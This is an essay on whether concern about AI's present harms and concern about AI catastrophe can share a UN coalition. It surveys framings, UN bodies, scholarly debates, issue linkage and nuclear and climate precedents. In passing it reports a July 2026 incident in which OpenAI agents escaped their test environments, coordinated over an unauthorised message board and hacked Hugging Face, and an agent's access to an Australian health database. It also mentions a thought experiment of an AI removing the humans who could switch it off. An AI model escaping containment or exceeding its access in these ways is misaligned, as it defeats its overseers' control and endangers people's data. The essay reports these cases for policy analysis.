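# Whether concern about AI's present harms and concern about AI catastrophe can share a diplomatic coalition

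## Two descriptions of AI risk and the UN bodies that hear them

Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014, when a disarmament forum in Geneva took up weapons that choose their own targets. The subject has since spread through most of the UN, and by September 2026 a majority of speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned it. Diplomats disagree about what the danger is. Some governments, and many campaigners, point to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, lost dignity or unlawful killing. Others point to a disaster that more powerful systems might cause, above all if people lost control of them.

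Can governments concerned about AI's present harms and those concerned about AI catastrophe form one coalition that works for the same UN texts and institutions, or do the two concerns compete for the same limited attention? The answer matters because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, while the United States and China host most of the leading AI companies.

### Three framings

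People who use the present-harm framing describe AI risk as injury happening now. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African AI policy, lists electoral disinformation, algorithmic bias, the misuse of surveillance and job losses among the harms already emerging on the continent. This case does not depend on forecasts. Cheap, widely available systems can do the damage, and the remedies are fairly ordinary, such as election law, data protection and regulators with the power to inspect an algorithm.

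People who use the catastrophe framing describe AI risk as a possible large-scale disaster, caused mostly by loss of control or misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The misuse they have in mind would kill on a large scale, for instance if someone used a model to help build a biological weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reprints the best-known short version of this view, which hundreds of AI experts signed: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

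Such warnings rested mainly on argument for years, but by September 2026 diplomats had an incident to cite. In July a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had escaped its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI set out the details just as the General Assembly opened. France then used its presidency of the Security Council to convene ministers on loss of control and other risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The remedies that follow from this framing apply to a handful of companies: tests before release, outside evaluation, or pacing, which means slowing frontier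 development so that safeguards can keep up.

An event that has already happened can still belong to the catastrophe framing. The July breakout does, because people infer from it that more capable agents might one day escape in a way nobody could reverse. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. One diplomat could accurately present that as a failure to protect citizens' data, and another could accurately present it as a warning about control. Autonomous weapons can also be described in both ways, which is one reason to think a shared coalition is possible.

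Many developing countries most often use a third framing, the access framing, in which the main AI problem is unequal access to computing power, data, skills and a say in the rules. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, put this very clearly in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all governments, when it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for permanent capacity-building (money, training and infrastructure that help poorer states use, develop and govern AI) and for new voluntary financing to pay for it. Near the end of its statement, the group endorsed human oversight and safeguards against bias and discrimination, but it did not mention loss of control.

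People without access to AI lose something today, and some campaigners treat that as a present harm, but the remedy they need conflicts with the remedies for other AI risks. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two civil society coalitions, told the same Dialogue that AI innovation had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). A campaigner who fears discriminatory surveillance wants less of a certain kind of AI, and a scientist who fears loss of control wants frontier development to slow down, while a finance minister with an access complaint wants more AI, sooner and on better terms.

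Governments have described this tension themselves. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, who took calls for pacing seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president said more bluntly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Demands for access can also act as a condition on the present-harm agenda. In another 2026 statement, the Group of 77 argued that talk of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside concrete efforts to close technological divides. The programme for the Global Dialogue (United Nations, 2026) also lists AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights as separate themes.

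Counting every call for data centres as concern about present harm would make that camp look far larger than it is. If rich states then paid for computing power in return for poorer states' support on frontier safety, the deal would look like a coalition between states worried about present harm and states worried about catastrophe, when the poorer states had traded their votes for investment.

### The actors, and a common assumption about them

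Two overlapping blocs speak for developing countries at the UN. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961 by states that declined to join either side in the Cold War, is most active on security and disarmament. The Group of 77 focuses on economic issues. According to its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), it dates from a joint declaration of seventy-seven developing countries in 1964 and now represents two thirds of the world's nations. It speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", so its statements represent both a country with some of the world's leading AI laboratories and countries that have none.

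Middle powers have diplomatic weight but no leading role in frontier AI. Brazil, South Korea, Türkiye and Canada are the usual examples, though the category is loose and Brazil also belongs to the Group of 77. Three of their leaders emphasized different things in September 2026. Türkiye's president urged a UN convention on AI, Brazil's president attacked technology companies for what Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported as "a race with no ethical boundaries", and South Korea's president spoke mostly about sharing the benefits.

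The frontier-lab countries are the states that host the leading AI developers, chiefly the United States and China. The term refers to their governments, which often disagree with the laboratories. Civil society covers the campaigns, research institutes and professional networks that lobby all of these states but have no vote. It is also divided. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, lists race and "digital dehumanisation" among its issues, while many signatories of the extinction statement work in AI research.

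Several states don't fit well into any of these groups. The United Kingdom hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory with an American parent company. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how the British government launched the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and then joined the United States in refusing to endorse the statement of the Paris summit in 2025. Its prime minister now wants its G20 presidency to produce a single set of global principles and standards. France is equally hard to classify. President Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the race for frontier models, and in the same speech he called for the capacity to audit them. Both countries also hold permanent seats on the Security Council, unlike ordinary middle powers. India belongs to both developing-country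 blocs, yet its foreign minister stressed each nation's right to develop its own models.

The common assumption that poorer states speak of present harm and frontier-lab countries speak of catastrophe is only partly right. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* finds that African AI policy has little safety content, and that this content is overwhelmingly about near-term concerns. But it describes the development framing as "universal and dominant", which suggests that these governments put access to AI ahead of present harm. African researchers have also looked beyond near-term concerns. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) includes the deliberate weaponisation of AI among the continent's risks and cites work by Cecil Abungu and colleagues on why Global South countries need to care about highly capable systems. Research papers are not government policy, so these show only that the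 concern exists among researchers.

The other half of the assumption looks weaker still, because neither the American nor the Chinese government sounds much like it suggests, whatever people in their laboratories believe. President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. China's ambassador to the UN spoke about access in May 2026, saying that people everywhere should share the gains from AI equally, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026).

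### What each UN body can do

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations. Most questions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but recommendations on international peace and security need two thirds, so a text that treats AI as a threat to peace may face a higher bar than one that treats it as a matter of development. The Assembly also approves the UN's budget and can create its own bodies, which is how it set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a treaty.

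The General Assembly does much of its work in six Main Committees, in which all members sit. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and the Second handles economic and financial questions. Each sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly for a final decision. This division of labour affects what a text on AI can contain. In November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance which, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), left out military uses. A state that worries about both biased public services and autonomous weapons therefore usually has to pursue them in different committees, often through different diplomats.

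The Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and security. It has five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. All UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, which gives it a power the Assembly lacks. Decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States and China can each block any binding measure on frontier AI. A briefing like the one France convened needs no such agreement, but it creates no obligations.

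The Geneva conference works under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026, a blog's summary of Guardian reporting), so any party can block a proposal. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

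### Declarations, resolutions and treaties

These bodies produce texts with very different legal force. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, that creates legal rights and duties. It binds only the states that join it, usually by ratification. If neither the United States nor China ratified a treaty to restrain frontier AI, it would bind mainly countries that do not develop frontier AI.

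A declaration normally sets out principles without creating legal obligations. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that negotiators often choose the word to show that they do not intend to bind themselves. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both supported, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models but was not legally binding. Some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, and others gain legal weight over time, as parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights have done.

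A resolution is a formal decision of a UN body, and its legal force depends on which body adopts it. The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every member. The General Assembly cannot make law for states, according to a study of its resolutions by the Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, though its recommendations can help international law develop. This leaves campaigners with an uncomfortable choice, because developing countries can outvote everyone else in the Assembly, but its resolutions on AI don't oblige anyone to change what a laboratory does.

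### Four tests of a shared coalition

Many of these texts require little of their supporters, so a joint statement alone proves little about a coalition. Four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest, give a better measure.

1. States voice both concerns. This asks whether the same government speaks of present harm and of catastrophe. Speeches are cheap, and a foreign ministry can fit both subjects into one paragraph for two audiences. It is also easy to misread the result. Dar's line about gatekeeping joins pacing to access, and on its own it would not count, because it contains nothing about people whom AI is already injuring.

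2. An agreed text names both. Governments now have to settle on wording, and some of them have to accept a phrase they would rather have left out. A general reference to "risks" is not enough, since each side can read its own fear into it. Agreement can also hide a split. Natorski describes two Assembly resolutions on AI, one promoted by the United States and one by China, that passed without a vote. European and other developed countries made up most of the first sponsors of the American text, and developing countries those of the Chinese one.

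3. States vote together. A recorded vote shows which governments stood behind a text and which did not. It counts only if the text itself names both concerns, and even then states may be voting on the sponsor. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the Second Committee's vote on the Russian draft exposed divisions over the UN's role in AI, which is a different quarrel from the one over which risks matter. The test cannot be run at all where states decide by consensus, as in Geneva.

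4. Each accepts a cost for the other's concern. A government worried mainly about catastrophe might accept binding limits on its own police surveillance, and one worried mainly about discrimination might accept inspections or delays that keep the newest models from its companies. Issue linkage, which joins two demands in one package so that states wanting only one of them accept both, is the usual diplomatic route to such a bargain. Money for capacity-building is the hardest case to judge. Funds for data centres would answer the access complaint. To count as a concession on present harm, the money would have to pay for something like a regulator able to stop a discriminatory system.

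## Arguments that the two concerns compete, and arguments that they combine

Researchers argued over this question years before it reached the Security Council. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who wanted attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted it on far more powerful future systems. The division roughly matches the present-harm and catastrophe framings that governments use now, and much of what diplomats hear about competition between the two comes from that older dispute.

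### How talk of catastrophe could crowd out present harm

The argument that the two concerns compete is that time and money are limited. Parliaments have few days for hearings, foundations have fixed budgets, and a small country's mission to the UN may have one diplomat who covers AI along with several other subjects. If that diplomat spends an hour on rogue superintelligence, there is an hour less for facial recognition. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published after the extinction statement of 2023, warned that a focus on human extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

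Scarcity alone would not favour either side, but the critics add that the people who worry about catastrophe have more money and better access. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made this charge early, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She wrote that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was driving the research agenda in AI, "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". On this view, worry about dangerous AI distracts people and also gives them a reason to build powerful systems.

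The fullest recent version of this argument is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. The paper reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also traces a route from the foundation into the US Senate, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

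These facts are stronger evidence of unequal resources than of displacement. A foundation concerned about extinction might otherwise have spent the $336 million on pandemics, in which case campaigners against biased algorithms lost nothing. The fellowship shows that one side had access to a senator's office, but Loi and colleagues do not identify a discrimination bill that Heinrich dropped as a result.

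Their second argument concerns moral arithmetic. Some effective altruists hold a view known as longtermism, in which an action's effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Followers of this view often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. Suppose one programme would certainly save a million lives, while another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the extinction programme saves 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than the first. If ten trillion people who might live in the future also count, it saves ten million, ten times as many as the first. By this reasoning, reducing extinction risk would take priority over almost anything a government could do for its present citizens, and the calculation leaves out rights such as dignity.

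Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives could in theory inform each other, but that dialogue fails in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other". They also object to the probabilities, which researchers get by asking experts for opinions about events that have never happened.

This is a good objection to longtermism, but it applies to only some of the people who fear catastrophe. The argument that catastrophe overrides present harms depends on counting the unborn, which a foreign minister doesn't need to do. Suppose she thinks there is a one per cent chance that somebody will use an AI model this decade to start a pandemic that kills twenty million people. The expected loss is 200,000 lives, all of people living now, and she can weigh that against discrimination or surveillance without either overwhelming the other.

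Finally, the critics argue that talk of catastrophe suits the companies. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, list harms that AI already causes, among them wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing. They contrast these harms with the voluntary commitments that AI executives made when they met President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call "toothless". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in the paper presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the drive to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and argue that its promoters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. AlgorithmWatch argues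 more simply that a company can worry about extinction in public without hurting its current business, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

A fair test of this claim is how companies respond when a legislature acts on worries about catastrophe. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable models, to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, also describes powerful lobbies that work against regulation. So the critics are right about warnings that lead to voluntary pledges and research grants, which cost a company little, but mostly wrong about warnings that lead to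 binding limits.

The charge that catastrophe campaigners worry about imaginary machines has held up less well. Hanna and Bender based part of their case on the claim that language models cannot reason, and compared them to a toy that gives random answers. That description no longer fits after the July 2026 breakout, although human extinction is still a prediction.

### The same complaint in reverse

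People who fear catastrophe have their own version of the competition argument, in which present harms get all the attention. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, reviewed the main attempts to regulate AI and found that lawmakers had dealt with privacy, consumer safety, discrimination and similar matters one at a time. They argue that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI directly confronts the risk of extinction. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, and the Trump administration revoked it.

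They overstate the gap in Europe, since the AI Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control" among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act places extra duties on their developers. Their broader observation is still plausible. Someone arrested because of a faulty face match can testify to a committee and sue, whereas a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims who could do either.

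Their remedy comes from the same body of law that present-harm campaigners use. It has two parts:

- The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that states should not postpone protective measures against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law, although they concede that lawyers still dispute its exact content.
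- Human rights law obliges states to protect the right to life. Read with the precautionary principle, they argue, this duty covers threats of uncertain probability, and so it requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

A court might well reject that reading, but it is still useful to diplomats, because a government that already accepts human rights law as a basis for rules on surveillance could also accept it as a basis for rules on frontier models.

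The two complaints could both be right, because they rest on different measures. Loi and colleagues count research grants and find funding moving towards catastrophic risk, while Druzin and colleagues count laws and find legislators attending to present harms. Neither count shows that a gain for one concern caused a loss for the other, so researchers have since run experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias.

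### Two labels that hide four disagreements

Other scholars reply that the argument rests on a bad distinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers on AI ethics used the terms "near-term" and "long-term" and found that they ran together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or effects far into the future.
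- Certainty: whether to concentrate on problems that people understand well or on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to put the largest first.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. An algorithm that unfairly denies loans is a present-day system with a well-understood effect, yet it could deepen inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglected cases like this because they fit neither label. The labels also led opponents to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the risk of superintelligence, by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other scholars pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed it was near. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was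 important and feasible today.

The same confusion can mislead a diplomat building a coalition, because two governments that say in speeches that they prioritise present harms may have different reasons. One may discount catastrophe because it wants firm evidence, and an incident like the July breakout could change its mind. Another may discount it because its citizens have urgent problems now, and more evidence about frontier models will not change its position.

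Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, give each camp a practical reason to care about the other's work. Policies and collaborations that people develop now, on matters such as privacy and bias, could shape how societies handle much more powerful systems. People working on immediate problems could in turn use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Even so, people have limited time, and the two concerns can still compete for it.

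In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, published in the magazine Inkstick, the American foreign policy specialist Heather Ashby argues that governments should address both kinds of risk and stop using limited resources as an excuse. She names the United Nations as one of the best places to do this and suggests that the Non-Aligned Movement take up the subject too, because meetings of the richer countries had dominated the discussion. She does not explain how a small foreign ministry would staff both agendas. The argument that the two concerns compete is strongest for such ministries, because they have to choose between talks on discrimination and talks on loss of control, while a large ministry can send a team to each.

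Individual experts, at least, can hold both views. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, belongs to an AI policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study. In 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she said the group believed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the statement on AI harms that Nelson was sharing.

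### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

The two camps might want some of the same rules even if they never settle their argument. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) explains how this could work using an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do and leave aside why. Lawyers use such agreements when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and a shared practical problem cannot wait. The usual example is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters came from religious and political traditions that could not have agreed on where rights come from.

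Stix and Maas support the proposal with three episodes from the history of technology. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology specialists fell into a public feud that reduced their field to a caricature and may have cost them influence over policy. By contrast, biologists worried about genetic engineering met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, set common standards and informed public debate for years. From the 1950s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a shared set of policy goals, which helped to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. Stix and Maas conclude that experts influence policy more when they act together, and that policymakers who see a divided field may treat its members as rival lobbies. Three cases that they chose themselves cannot prove this, but the mechanism is believable.

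For AI, they identify several policies that both camps could support:

| Policy | Reason from present harm | Reason from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on publishing risky research | Criminals and abusers could use it now | Open release of advanced AI could become dangerous |
| Regulation of military AI | Systems may kill people unlawfully | Autonomous systems could escalate or escape control |
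| Measures against AI disinformation | It damages elections and public debate | A misinformed society handles a crisis badly |
| Limits on manipulation and surveillance | They violate privacy and autonomy | A regime could lock in its values permanently |

Stix and Maas give the reasons for most of these themselves. For military AI, they note that activists, lawyers and groups from both camps had already worked together for years, and the reasons in the table are the ones each side usually gives.

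Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in the idea. An agreement of this kind is brittle, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying, and a new kind of AI system could split the partners without warning. It is also a stopgap, and partners who sign too soon may cut short discussions that would have led them to a better policy. The third weakness matters most at the UN. Partners who need something as definite as a certification scheme with named safety tests may agree only on a vague principle such as responsible development, which hides their differences and leaves them without a policy.

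Agreeing to a rule without sharing the reasons for it is also harder for states than for scholars, because a government that endorses the rule may have to change its police practices or slow down an industry. Outside testing of models before release is about the best subject for such an agreement, since one inspection could check whether a model produces discriminatory results and whether it gives help with biological weapons. The partners would still have to decide which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails one.

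### When present harms add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves cause a catastrophe, by distinguishing two ways AI might bring about an irreversible collapse. If so, the two camps would have much more in common than a few policies.

On the "decisive" account, catastrophe comes suddenly. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It removes the humans who might switch it off and turns everything else into paperclips. On the "accumulative" account, smaller disruptions build up over years and weaken the institutions that would otherwise absorb a shock, until some modest event triggers a collapse.

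Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to describe the stages. An initial disturbance, perhaps as small as a faulty model or a wave of false news, spreads through connections between systems, and feedback makes it larger. Past some threshold, a further small disturbance causes an abrupt, irreversible change. She compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

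Her main illustration is a fictional account of the world in 2040. Fake material has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these would count today as a social harm, and a government could survive any one of them. The danger comes from how they interact. For instance, surveillance provokes resistance, which provokes more surveillance, and the institutions that might have dealt with mass unemployment lose public trust.

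AlgorithmWatch arrives at a similar chain of events from the opposite direction. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, leaving governments unable to coordinate and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. They complain that longtermists give this route far less attention than misaligned AI, perhaps because the route is harder to model.

The accumulative account could help a coalition, because it would give a government that cares only about catastrophe its own reason to support rules on surveillance and disinformation. But Kasirzadeh offers it as a thought experiment, and she does not estimate how likely the collapse is or say where the critical thresholds lie. Without those thresholds, nobody can say which present harms are dangerous enough to belong on a catastrophe agenda. She also accepts that not every present harm would qualify. An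 algorithm that wrongly cuts off a few hundred families from benefits is unjust even if it never threatens civilisation, and a campaigner might reasonably refuse an alliance in which those families matter only as an early warning.

The policy aims also differ. People who fear a sudden catastrophe, such as one caused by a paperclip-maximizing AI, want control over a few laboratories, and stronger institutions would help only if they used their strength for that. The accumulative account gives these people a reason to add social protections to their list of policies but no reason to drop anything from it, so it increases the demand on diplomats' time.

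### Why countries without AI laboratories might fear catastrophe

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make a related case to governments with many urgent problems in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define highly capable AI as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. They tie each of six risks to something that already makes many poorer countries vulnerable.

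AI could take away the economic advantage of cheap labour. Companies moved call centres and IT work to poorer countries because wages there were low, and they could automate that work at home instead. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020, and cheaper autonomous weapons could make such wars more frequent and more deadly. A government with a history of repression could use AI agents to track its critics around the clock where courts and data protection laws are too weak to stop it. Manipulation could work especially well where people trust technology highly and have had less schooling. Models trained mainly on Western material could push other cultures aside. The last risk is loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its makers never intended and causes mass death.

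Five of the six extend harms that people in these countries already know. A minister can therefore take highly capable AI seriously without first accepting claims about machines escaping human control, which makes the paper better for recruiting than the extinction statement. On the sixth, Abungu and colleagues write that a mass-casualty event is a disaster anywhere, but is particularly unjust where the victims live in poor countries and the technology mainly benefited rich ones.

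Abungu and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that a regulator in Nairobi can do little about a model after a company in California has released it. If a country tried to block a dangerous model, its citizens would use private networks to get round the block, as people do in China. The computers running the model would probably be abroad, outside the country's jurisdiction, and its regulators have little money and few specialists. They therefore want like-minded states to form coalitions that press the companies and their home governments during development. On this reasoning, present-harm campaigners who worry about weak regulators should also support controls on frontier laboratories.

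The two concerns are easier to combine in argument than in politics. Abungu and colleagues cite an international survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They treat that trust as a vulnerability, but it also means that a politician in those countries has more to gain by promising AI than by warning against it. A government that accepts the economic argument could also draw the opposite conclusion from it. If AI will make rich countries richer still, the obvious response is to demand a share, which is the access framing again.

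### Trading one demand for another

Two sides can agree for different reasons only if they want the same policy. Where no such policy exists, diplomats can use issue linkage, trading one demand for another. In an invented example, State A fears catastrophe and wants limits on frontier AI, which would be worth 5 to it. State B would lose 3 from the limits, perhaps because new models would reach its companies later and at higher prices. B wants capacity funding worth 5 to it, and A would lose 3 by paying for it. The numbers measure only how much each government cares.

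| Proposal | State A | State B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on frontier AI alone | +5 | −3 | B refuses |
| Capacity funding alone | −3 | +5 | A refuses |
| Both in one package | 5 − 3 = +2 | 5 − 3 = +2 | Both accept |
| Both, if the limits also cut B's access | 5 − 3 = +2 | 5 − 6 = −1 | B refuses |

The package succeeds because each state gives up something it values less than what it receives, though neither has changed its mind about which risk matters. In the last row, the limits also reduce B's access to advanced models, so B loses 6 from them. B then does better by rejecting the package, which is the danger Pakistan raised when it warned that pacing could become gatekeeping.

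A could still rescue that deal by raising its payment by any amount between 1 and 2. A gains 2 from the package and B loses 1, so both would then come out ahead. If B loses more than 7 from the limits, no extra payment can save the package, because that loss exceeds everything A stands to gain. The design of the limits therefore matters as much as the size of the payment. Limits that apply only to training the largest new models, and leave B free to use existing ones, might keep B's loss from the limits near 3.

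The table leaves out two problems, the first of which is timing. If B accepts the limits this year and A promises the money for next year, A can collect its gain of 5 and then not pay, leaving B with a loss of 3. B will want the money first or some way to withdraw its consent.

The other is that A and B may be unable to deliver the limits, which would fall mostly on companies in the United States and China. Suppose a third state, C, hosts the laboratories and would lose 10 from the limits. A and B could sign their bargain without C, but it would not restrain the laboratories.

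Money for data centres does not help a citizen denied a loan by a biased system, so a deal offering that money will address present harms only if a negotiator asks for terms that cover them.

### The nuclear ban and the climate talks as precedents

Diplomats have tried before to combine concern about present harm with concern about future catastrophe. The closest parallel is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt at the UN on 7 July 2017, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. For decades governments had argued about nuclear weapons mainly in terms of strategy and deterrence. Campaigners and a group of non-nuclear states, including Austria and Mexico, shifted the debate to what the weapons do to people. They held three conferences on the humanitarian consequences, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit, Mexico, and Vienna in 2014,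 where survivors spoke alongside scientists who had modelled the effects of a nuclear war.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons addresses both past harm and the risk of catastrophe. In the preamble, the states recognise the suffering of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and of people harmed by nuclear tests, and also refer to "grave implications for human survival". Article 6 obliges parties to help victims under their jurisdiction and to clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of bombs, joined in 2019. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021 and now has more than seventy parties.

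The coalition against nuclear weapons worked partly because the same weapons had caused the harm and threatened the catastrophe. Abolishing them would address the concerns of a Hiroshima survivor and a scientist worried about nuclear winter equally well. Few AI systems combine present harm and catastrophic risk in this way. Autonomous weapons come closest, but the software that screens welfare claims and the model that might help design a virus are usually different systems controlled by different organizations.

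The treaty has so far failed to restrain the states that matter most. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to become parties. The treaty's supporters had offered the nuclear-armed states nothing in exchange for giving up their arsenals, so all nine were in the position of state C in the invented example. Most of the parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so they gave up little by joining the ban. Its defenders reply that stigma works slowly. The Dutch pension fund ABP did announce in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, though this is far short of disarmament.

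The climate talks brought in the powerful states, but the bargain was much slower and looser. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, richer countries agreed to help poorer ones pay to limit emissions and adapt to a changing climate. At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries made the package more explicit by promising to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. Nearly every state then joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, and many developing countries put issue linkage in writing by making part of their promised emission cuts conditional on outside money.

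Donors met the target late, in 2022, when they provided about $116 billion, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which tracks the payments. Only about $32 billion of that went to adaptation. In 2024 rich countries agreed to raise the annual figure to $300 billion by 2035, though developing countries had called for $1.3 trillion.

Compensation for past damage took longest. Small island states proposed an international insurance scheme for victims of rising seas in 1991. Rich countries resisted anything that looked like liability, and although the Paris Agreement included an article on "loss and damage", the accompanying decision specified that the article gave no basis for compensation claims. Governments did not agree to create a loss-and-damage fund until November 2022, thirty-one years after the islands' proposal. It opened a year later with pledges of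 roughly $700 million, less than 1 percent of the $100 billion target.

A coalition on AI would face the same temptation as climate negotiators to fund preparation for future harms before redress for past ones. Capacity-building resembles climate adaptation funding, which rich states can present as investment. Redress for people an AI system has already injured resembles payment for loss and damage, and it raises the question of who is liable.

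Poorer countries also had more to trade in the climate talks than they have over AI. China became the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, and rich countries could not stabilise the climate without cuts in the developing world. Even so, global emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992, and the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Most developing countries have no frontier AI laboratory whose restraint they could trade for funding. They have votes, customers and data, and some have minerals that chipmakers need, but it is far from clear whether that is enough to make the United States or China accept limits.

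## Experiments, surveys and media counts on whether one risk crowds out the other

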